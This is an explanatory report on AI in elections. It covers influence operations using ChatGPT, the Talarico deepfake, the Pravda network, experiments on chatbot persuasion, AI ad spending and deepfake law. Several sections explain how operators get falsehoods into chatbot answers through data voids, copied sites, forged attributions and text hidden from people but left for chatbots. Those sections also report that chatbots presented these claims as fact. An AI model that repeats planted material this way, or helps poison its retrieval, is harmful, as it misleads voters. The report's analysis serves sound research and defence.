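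None of these operations was a swarm in Schroeder and colleagues' sense. People chose the topics, asked ChatGPT for batches of text and used some software to manage the accounts. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said the two operations it exposed in October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russian one spread some false claims widely enough to draw official denials, but it relied on invented leaks and a fake research centre whose local employees didn't know whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, the first time it had given that rating. The Chinese campaigns of fake comments were rated 1.

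These reports probably miss the most capable operators, who can run models privately and are less likely to attract notice. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status reports described wider operations with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI found no sign that the Chinese campaign had changed public opinion. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the debate about data centres.

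### Finding an audience

Most of these accounts failed because almost nobody saw their posts, and even very persuasive posts achieve little without readers. AI makes comments easier to write, but a thousand accounts followed only by each other still have no outside audience.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that agents can join existing communities. The Reddit experiment supports this, since its accounts needed no followers to reach people who were waiting for replies. Operators are trying the same elsewhere. According to OpenAI, internal reports from one of the Chinese campaigns recommended giving accounts believable daily lives and using Facebook groups to reach new people. An operator can also buy an audience. One of the "No Bell" pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operation acquired it from someone else.

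Fake participants would find most communities harder to join than r/ChangeMyView, where posters want long replies from strangers. In a neighbourhood group, regular members know each other, and twenty newcomers with the same view on a local election would stand out. An operator could avoid this by adding them over a year, but that would once have required paying staff to make small talk. AI agents could do it for very little money, and this would be their biggest difference from the operations on record.

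No one yet knows whether fake participants who appear to agree with each other would change anyone's mind. Researchers could test this directly by adding groups of agreeing personas to some randomly chosen discussions and not to others, then asking readers for their own views. After the reaction to the Zurich experiment, few universities are likely to run such a test without participants' consent, but participants who have been told that some accounts may be fake will read the discussion differently.

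## Fabricated evidence and how it enters chatbots' answers

Most of the fake accounts that OpenAI exposed failed because almost nobody read their posts. An operator can avoid this problem by placing a fabrication where a source that people already consult, such as a newspaper, search engine or chatbot, will repeat it. The false video about James Talarico took about a day to get from an obscure X account into the answers of Google's and Microsoft's chatbots.

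### How the Talarico video spread

The makers of the video surrounded one false claim with true details. In the video, a figure using the stolen identity of one of Talarico's former students says that Talarico sexually assaulted him in 2012. Talarico taught English at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and the real man was in his class, so a suspicious viewer who looked up the school and the dates would have found them correct. The real man denied the claim in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He said that the figure was not him, that Talarico had been "a great teacher" and that someone had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page.

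The operators prepared the account in advance. It was created in September and listed Romania as its sign-up country, according to a PolitiFact fact-check reproduced in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026). Shalev (2026) writes in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. Shalev's newsletter is partisan, but this sequence fits OpenAI's finding that a post's reach depends mostly on the popularity of the account that posts it.

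The 850,000 views in the first day may overstate the human audience, because a view count can include bots and repeat views by the same person. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found signs of inflated views on fake election videos from another Russian operation, Matryoshka. X suspended the original account, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026).

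The evidence connecting the video to Storm-1516 is circumstantial but fairly strong. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video to the group with high confidence. Darren Linvill, a media forensics researcher at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work. In 2024, Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Linvill says the group paid an actor from West Africa to play the accuser in a video, which the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes as an impersonation made without AI. This kind of attack was therefore already possible without AI, which in the new video replaced the actor and let the operators imitate a particular person's face.

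### Data voids

When somebody invents an event, their account is at first the only one, because journalists don't report events that never happened. Researchers call this a data void, meaning a topic on which a search finds little or no reliable information. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and it also affects chatbots that search the web.

On 21 October, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for reports on the Talarico video, using his name together with "former student" and "video", and found none from established outlets. That morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. By the next day, Lead Stories, NewsGuard and PolitiFact had published fact-checks.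 The void in coverage had lasted only a day or two, but early voting had already begun.

AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, linked to pages that didn't mention the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A reader who saw the links without opening them would have thought that several sources confirmed it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews, as NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small share were fabricated.

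NewsGuard's test shows how the chatbots would have answered a voter, but nobody has published how many voters asked. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but gives no figures. The danger may be greater for people who have already seen a false claim. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a politician faces a particular accusation has usually heard it somewhere and wants to check, so a false answer misleads the more careful members of the audience. Aslett and colleagues found in 2024 that looking up misinformation through ordinary searches could also make it more believable.

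Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment. A month earlier, both had announced safeguards for the midterm elections. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that election information "changes quickly" and can be incomplete or contested.

### What a model has learned and what it looks up

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. The text used to train the model may contain it, and the model can then repeat it without searching for it. Or the chatbot may find it while answering. Software turns the user's question into one or more searches, collects passages from the highest-ranking pages and adds them to the text the model reads before it replies.

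| | Training data | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Time before a new claim can appear | Usually months, until the developer trains another model | Hours or less |
| What an operator needs | Enough text to get past the developer's filters and affect what the model learns | A page that ranks highly for the right question |
| What the user sees | An answer with no source | Usually an answer with links |
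| How the claim goes away | The developer retrains or replaces the model | The page disappears, or better pages outrank it |

Companies don't train and release a new model overnight, so the chatbots that repeated the accusation against Talarico almost certainly found it by searching. The same is true of any fabrication released in the last days of a campaign. Training matters more for gradually changing how a model describes a country or a war.

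The best evidence for the slow route is a study of how language models answer questions about governments, though it doesn't involve fabrications. Researchers at the University of Oregon, Purdue and other universities asked models about China's government and leaders, and got more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, according to NPR. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The most likely explanation is that a government that controls most of what appears in a language also controls much of what models learn from it. Few covert operators could produce that much text in English.

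Accurate text can enter models the same way. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the largest suspected attempt to get falsehoods into chatbots' answers. It began publishing two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By early 2025 it had at least 150 domains in at least 46 languages, according to the Daily Declaration (2025), which also cites an American Sunlight Project estimate of more than 10,000 articles a day. The network now has nearly 300 sites, according to the news site Decode39.

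In March 2025, NewsGuard announced that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. It had questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network promoted, and 33% of the answers repeated the claims. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models, which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that models will learn them or find them in searches.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed both the figure and the explanation. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard also sells products meant to keep falsehoods out of AI systems, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

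In their own test, on 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked every question from both Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different occasions. This produced:

*13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 copies = 416 answers*

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, these citations would turn up across all kinds of questions, but they did not find that pattern.

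| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The chatbots cited Pravda only when a question was so narrow that reliable outlets had written little about it. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these gaps in coverage, or data voids, explain the citations better than grooming does. Most of the citations came with a warning that the claims were unverified or came from a disinformation campaign. But in about ten answers, the chatbot presented a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make an invented story look like an open question.

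The study explains the Pravda citations better than the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, while Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations but gave few false answers. Only four answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. Gemini's mistakes must have had another cause, such as other websites, something in its training data or chance. Chance probably played a part, since Gemini's copies disagreed 17% of the time when asked whether a claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

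Grooming and data voids are also more compatible than the study's title suggests. A data void explains why a search finds nothing reliable, but someone still has to write the false page it finds. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting any of them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it mostly translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

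Copying can also make a false claim look better supported. Decode39 reported that 11 Pravda sites repeated a false claim that 450 people a month were dying in the Tisza River as they fled to Hungary to escape Ukraine's draft. Ukrainian officials put the deaths on all of the country's borders at 70 in four years. Like the five accounts run by one operator in the earlier example, the 11 sites together are no stronger evidence than one of them. But a chatbot that counts agreeing pages without checking who runs them could treat them as 11 independent sources.

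Chatbots sometimes repeat fabricated stories even when reliable information about the source is available. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories from 167 fake local news sites connected to John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who is thought to run CopyCop's sites. Chatbots presented some of the stories as fact, including one about a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). The New York Times had reported on Dougan's work on its front page a month before.

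### The newest measurements

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested the six most popular chatbots in the United States on 15 falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, all less than eight months old. They asked one neutral question about each falsehood and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Result |
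|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | On 15 falsehoods, some worded to get past safety filters | 10 | 33% of answers repeated the falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 4 | 5% of answers supported it |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 falsehoods | 6 | About 75% of answers debunked it |

These figures don't show a trend, because each test counted something different. In the 2026 test, the quarter of answers that did not debunk a falsehood included muddled ones that were partly right. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

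NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, which the earlier tests had not done. It counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, which is close to the definition of a data void. Searches failed more often than chatbots left the falsehoods unchallenged. The chatbots had evidently either found better pages or discounted the ones they found. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, described cases where a chatbot found him the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

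The AI summaries above search results did worse than ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the falsehoods most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not, although Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions. Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it, but this doesn't address new false claims.

NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every falsehood in this test, and many of them had been circulating for months. The Talarico answers came within a day, before most fact-checks existed. The test is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots handle a new fabrication in its first hours, when the risk is highest. Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users rarely meet these falsehoods, because doing so requires very specific questions about poorly covered topics. That argument is reasonable for weapons laboratories in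 Armenia, but less convincing for a Senate candidate two weeks before an election, when it is ordinary to search for his name and a rumour.

### Borrowing a trusted name

An operator can also do without a data void by making the fabrication appear to come from a source that people and chatbots already trust, and the easiest way to do this is forgery. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta's chatbot replied that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported it. *Le Point* had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding, and the chatbot repeated the forged attribution as fact. It did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Russian fakes of this kind rose by 850% in one year, according to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media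 Brands*.

Getting a real publication to print the material is harder but makes it more convincing. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation it calls "Bogus Bylines". According to *Iranian campaign planted fake articles in real U.S. publications using ChatGPT* (Mark, 2026), the operators invented seven Western journalists and placed roughly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets worldwide, including several in the United States. The number of articles rose after the US-Iran war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

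The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Farsi and used it to revise the articles and their pitches to editors. In 2020, Russia had recruited freelancers for similar work. They were native writers, but they could reveal the operation. Using a language model instead removes that risk and lets someone with limited English pass as an American columnist.

Many of the articles may have contained few false statements. A sincere critic of the war could have written the one titled "The Iran War and the Collapse of Western Moral Credibility". The deception was about the author, who worked for one side in the war. Readers who knew this would have judged the argument differently, and the editors would presumably have rejected the article.

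The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time included a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published was original research by its local employees. Like CopyCop's rewritten news articles, this genuine material could make the source look reliable.

No published evidence shows that the planted articles affected chatbots' answers, but the articles would be difficult to filter out. A developer can block a list of Pravda domains, whereas blocking a real newspaper because it once printed a fake columnist's work would also remove its accurate reporting.

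### When optimisation becomes deception

Political campaigns have begun openly trying to change what chatbots say about candidates, as The New York Times reported in July 2026. Companies have done something similar for decades through search engine optimisation, adjusting their web pages to rank higher in search results. It is not deceptive for a campaign to publish a clear account of its candidate's housing plan, or to correct an old biography that chatbots keep repeating. If a candidate has had almost no press coverage, such material may even fill a data void with accurate information.

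A campaign engages in deception when it deliberately creates a false belief, even if that belief isn't about the candidate. A campaign that sets up ten "local news" sites and publishes only true stories on them still deceives readers into thinking that ten independent newsrooms reached the same view. The Iranian operation similarly deceived readers about authorship. Text that a campaign hides from human visitors but leaves for chatbots to read is also hard to defend, because it is meant to influence an answer without letting the voter see the source.

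Claims that are true but selective are the difficult case. Voters who visit a candidate's website know that the campaign chose the facts, and they can allow for that. A chatbot may not tell them where the facts came from. Suppose a campaign's page says that crime fell by 12% while its candidate was mayor, but omits that it fell by 15% in neighbouring cities. On the website, this is ordinary political advertising. If a chatbot gives the 12% figure in its own words without naming the campaign, it presents a one-sided claim as a neutral fact.

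If a campaign writes a web page expecting a chatbot to repeat its claims without naming the source, it has deceived the voter who reads the answer. If it only wanted to inform visitors to its site, the fault lies mainly with the company that runs the chatbot. The page could be identical in both cases, so a rule against deceptive content would be hard to apply. A rule that chatbots must name the campaign as the source would not depend on anyone's intentions.

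## From changed opinions to changed election results

A false story spread through a chatbot, a fake newspaper or an advertisement changes an election's result only if it moves enough votes to overcome the winner's margin. Experiments have measured how far AI can shift people's preferences between real candidates, but not how those people then vote.

### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), reports the main experiments. Before national elections in three countries, the researchers randomly assigned people to chat with a language model that argued for one of two leading candidates. In the American version, participants rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with the model, according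 to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2025 | Poland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Time before the election | About two months | One week | Two weeks |
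| Shift among people who opposed the model's candidate | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump | About 10 points | About 10 points |
| Participants who said they would now vote differently | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

Published accounts differ on the size of the pro-Trump model's effect. Waldron (2026) gives it as 1.51 points in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives it as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Both figures are smaller than the pro-Harris model's effect and far smaller than the effects in Canada and Poland.

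Americans probably moved less because they already knew a lot about both candidates. Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland were newcomers to electoral politics, so voters had more to learn about them. A test in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Few people had firm views on the subject, and the shift also reached double digits.

About a third of the American effect remained a month later. For the pro-Harris model, that would leave a little over one point on the 100-point scale.

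The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence about policy. When the researchers stopped them from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made inaccurate claims more often. The researchers rated the claims with an AI fact-checker that they had compared with professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern.

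David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that the models probably reflect their training data, because right-leaning material online tends to be less accurate, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The experiments didn't test this explanation. The inaccurate claims gave the pro-Trump model no visible advantage. It was the less persuasive of the two American models, although the two talked to different voters.

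### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues estimated that their American conversations were about four times as persuasive as advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. That estimate relies on older studies of different people. Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which covers 19,145 people and seven models. In August 2025, they randomly assigned some participants to a campaign video and others to a chatbot arguing the same side. The figures are increases in the share of people who took that side.

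| | Chatbots, average of four models | Campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 pp | 13.5 pp |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 pp | 5.9 pp |

Only the first row is a randomised comparison. The minimum-wage video failed to play, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. They ran a second experiment in November 2025 with newer models but no video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the least, at 11.8.

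The chatbots also took more of each person's time than the video did. A typical conversation had seven turns, and in the August experiment the chatbot wrote 614 words. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A campaign with several minutes of a voter's attention could show several videos instead.

This study also complicates the evidence that chatbots persuade through facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to use information was the most effective one, but here it gave no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition. In the candidate experiments, by contrast, explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive tactics. Both findings are correlations, and a chatbot may urge action mainly when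 someone already agrees with it.

### How many votes a conversation is worth

Suppose one million people vote, 2% of them have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and the conversation changes the choice of 21 in every 100 of those who have one. The figure of 21 in every 100 was the immediate effect of one open conversation about basic income in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

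*1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.21 = 4,200 changed choices*

A candidate who wins by 0.5 percentage points is 5,000 votes ahead, and one who wins by 5 points is 50,000 ahead. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the 4,200 switches change the margin by 8,400 votes. That would overturn the half-point win but is only about a sixth of the five-point lead.

If the chatbot instead persuaded 4,200 of the trailing candidate's supporters to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home, each would change the margin by only one vote, and the candidate would still lose the closer race by 800 votes.

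The 21% figure is also generous. Every row of the table assumes that 20,000 people talk to the chatbot, and only the other assumptions about them change.

| Assumption | Share who switch | People who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect of the basic income conversation | 21% | 4,200 | 8,400 |
| The same, but half of them already support the chatbot's candidate | 10.5% | 2,100 | 4,200 |
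| The same as the first row, but 38% of the effect is left on election day | 8% | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Stated switching in Canada and Poland | 10% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Stated switching in the United States | 4% | 800 | 1,600 |

Only the first row overturns even the half-point margin. The second row matters because the basic income chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, whereas an operator who can't identify opponents will waste many conversations on people who already agree. The 38% in the third row is the share that lasted five weeks in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues.

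At the American rate, an operator's chatbot would need to talk to more than 62,500 voters, or 6.25% of the electorate, to overturn the half-point win. Overturning the five-point win would take conversations with more than 625,000 voters, or 62.5%. If the other side also ran a chatbot, some of the switches would cancel out.

### Why stated intentions overstate votes

All of these rates come from surveys, and Rand cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Participants in the candidate experiments said how they would vote if the election were held that day, minutes after hearing one side's case. Changing an answer has no consequences for them. Some of those who change their answer will never vote, and the rest will hear from the other candidate before voting. Some may also give the answer they think the researchers want.

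Changing what someone believes about a fact may not change their vote. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay on generative AI and elections, cites studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected people's false beliefs but had a negligible effect on how they felt about the candidate or how they intended to vote. A voter can accept that her candidate lied about crime figures and still support him because of his party.

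A single video moved opinion by 13.5 percentage points in the survey by Chen, Kalla and Le, but field experiments on ordinary campaigning have found much smaller effects. Simon and Altay quote an analysis of 49 such experiments by Kalla and Broockman, which found that advertising and campaign contact had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were small.

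Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, which allows a rough estimate for chatbots. If a conversation with a chatbot were four times as effective as advertising in real elections, as it seemed to be in the American survey, it would change fewer than four votes in every hundred. This estimate could be too low, because advertising achieves little partly because people ignore it, and a conversation is harder to ignore. It could also be too high, because advertising may have no effect on vote choice, in which case multiplying its effect by four would still give zero.

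### What a million dollars buys

In the MIT Technology Review article *The era of AI persuasion in elections is about to begin*, Tal Feldman and a co-author estimated that anyone could generate personalised, conversational messages for every registered voter in America for less than $1 million. The co-author repeats the figure on the website of Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a Stanford University programme, and calls the economics "what should truly alarm us".

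This is a believable estimate of the cost of writing the messages. The United States has about 174 million registered voters, according to the Census Bureau's survey, so $1 million allows just over half a cent for each. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation with an earlier model. At that rate, the total would be $8.7 million, though shorter messages or a cheaper model would reduce it. Even $8.7 million is a tiny fraction of the more than $15 billion that, according to Simon and Altay, was spent on the whole 2024 American election cycle.

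But the estimate covers only the text. Simon and Altay argue that AI makes tailored messages cheaper to create but not cheaper to deliver, because platforms still charge for access to people and every message competes with everything else on the screen. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 presidential election.

Suppose a platform charges $20 to show an advertisement to a thousand people. Inviting every registered voter once would cost about $3.5 million. If 0.88% of them started a conversation, as in the Meta test by Chen and colleagues, the campaign would get about 1.5 million conversations at roughly $2.30 each. If it also paid each person a dollar to talk, as the researchers did, the total would be about $3.30 per conversation, roughly 65 times the five cents spent on computing. The other 172 million voters would have seen only an advertisement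 for a chatbot.

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, but its political audience is smaller than its total number of users suggests. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is four times the reach in the worked example, but it is divided among several companies. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people asked chatbots for political facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for.

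Many more people come across AI answers without looking for them. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Only 1% considered AI their most credible source on the election.

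Wrong answers about dates and polling places are a separate risk, because they can keep people from voting without changing anyone's opinion. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible, were mostly accurate, at about 92 to 95%. The models did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The errors were ordinary mistakes, but a deliberate one could pass as an accident among them.

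### Slovakia, Romania and the elections of 2024

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is probably the election most often said to have been decided by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, during a legal pause in campaigning, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. His party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points.

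The pause made the recording harder to answer, but a five-point margin is a lot for one recording to produce in two days. To do so, it would have had to make about 75,000 people, or 2.5% of those who voted, switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Earlier polls differed on which party was ahead, so Smer's win does not show that opinion moved at the last minute.

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first. Intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to influencers in support of him. The court ruled on whether the election had been fair and lawful, which did not require estimating how many votes the TikTok campaign had won. The case is also weak evidence about AI, because people can coordinate accounts and pay influencers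 without it.

Simon and Altay conclude that the large effects many people predicted for AI in 2024 did not happen, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. They point out that attention is scarce and that most people get their news from a few sources they trust. People who want false stories that suit their side can already find plenty, and an old photograph with a false caption is usually good enough. Using AI to improve a video doesn't make the account that posts it more trustworthy.

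Their point about attention fits the record of fake accounts that almost nobody read. In July 2025 they could still write that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but Chen, Kalla and Le have since found newer models more persuasive than a campaign video. The point about trusted sources is also weaker when a false claim appears in a search engine's own summary.

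The 2024 elections were not much of a test of AI advertising either. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertisements, found only about $50,000 of spending on AI-made ones in that cycle, according to Xinhua. A large effect would probably have shown up in 2024, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. The 8,400 votes in the worked example are 0.84% of a million, less than the normal error in an opinion poll, so a campaign could decide a close race without causing a detectable change in the polls.

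### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

The total is probably too low, because the Wesleyan Media Project can count only the AI-generated advertisements it recognises. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for artificial images in the advertisements they already tracked. They had found 33 by May, 164 by early September and 220 by mid-October, the figure Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.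 Some of that growth may reflect better searching.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI-made videos carried no disclosure. The true share may be higher, because searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones.

These figures measure the use of AI, so they are a poor measure of deception. The $187 million is the cost of showing all advertisements made at least partly with AI, including those that used it only for background images. Even so, AI advertisements accounted for a small part of the spending. By early September the known ones had cost just under $80 million, while Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* gives a total of almost $3 billion for House, Senate and governors' races by 9 August.

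Some of the advertisements were obvious mockery. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six with AI-generated content about James Talarico. PolitiFact reports that one shows a lifelike Talarico declaring that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past him. Most viewers would probably take the scene as a joke, but some may still believe he said it. Other advertisements were harder to recognize as satire, such as a picture of a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

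The main assessment since the election is *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The results fit that title, since Republicans, who ran most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily, and Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country.

But results alone can't prove that the advertisements had no effect. The president was unpopular and voters were worried about the cost of living, so Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The advertisements may even have hurt the candidates they were meant to help. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* says evidence of a backlash is growing, and notes that Andrew Cuomo's AI-made attacks on Zohran Mamdani drew wide criticism in New York's 2025 mayoral race. Cuomo lost, but his loss is no better evidence of the advertisements'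 effect than Talarico's win.

A proper test would show AI advertisements in some randomly chosen areas and ordinary advertisements in others, then compare the votes. Precinct results are public, so researchers would not need to ask people how they voted. Campaigns could run such tests themselves, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Republican strategists told Javaid (2026) that campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* adds that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. That may make it cheaper to find the right voters, but the evidence so far suggests that tailoring the message itself adds little.

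### Disclosure and deepfake law

Bode and Groome report that no federal law governs the use of AI in American elections, but some general rules apply to particular uses. In February 2024, after a robocall imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an existing law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling doesn't cover online videos.

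More than half of states have filled some of the gap with laws on AI-made or deceptively altered election material. Most of these laws either require a label or prohibit certain deepfakes for a set period before a vote. Because the laws differ, an unlabelled advertisement may be illegal in one state and lawful in the next. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame this patchwork for the many advertisements without a label.

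Texas shows how little a law may achieve. In 2019 it made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only videos made to deceive, not satire. The Texas Tribune (2026) still called AI in political advertising "a free-for-all" during the state's primaries. The false accusation against Talarico appeared two weeks before election day and impersonated a real man, so it seems to be just what the law was written for. But Texas has no practical way to prosecute people in Russia.

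Broader laws have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which protects most political speech even when it is false. California passed two such laws in 2024. One banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in court.

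In August 2025, a federal judge struck down both laws. He found that the ban on deceptive content violated the First Amendment, and that the rules for platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what users post. He had blocked most of the ban a year earlier, partly because the label it required on parody would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

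A narrower law would have a better chance in court. It might require a short label on paid advertisements that show a real candidate saying or doing something they didn't, with an exception for obvious parody. It would cover many of the advertisements that campaigns ran in 2026, because their sponsors are American groups that a court can fine. It would do nothing about an anonymous video from abroad or a chatbot that misleads voters in private conversations.

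## False information aimed at investors and bank customers

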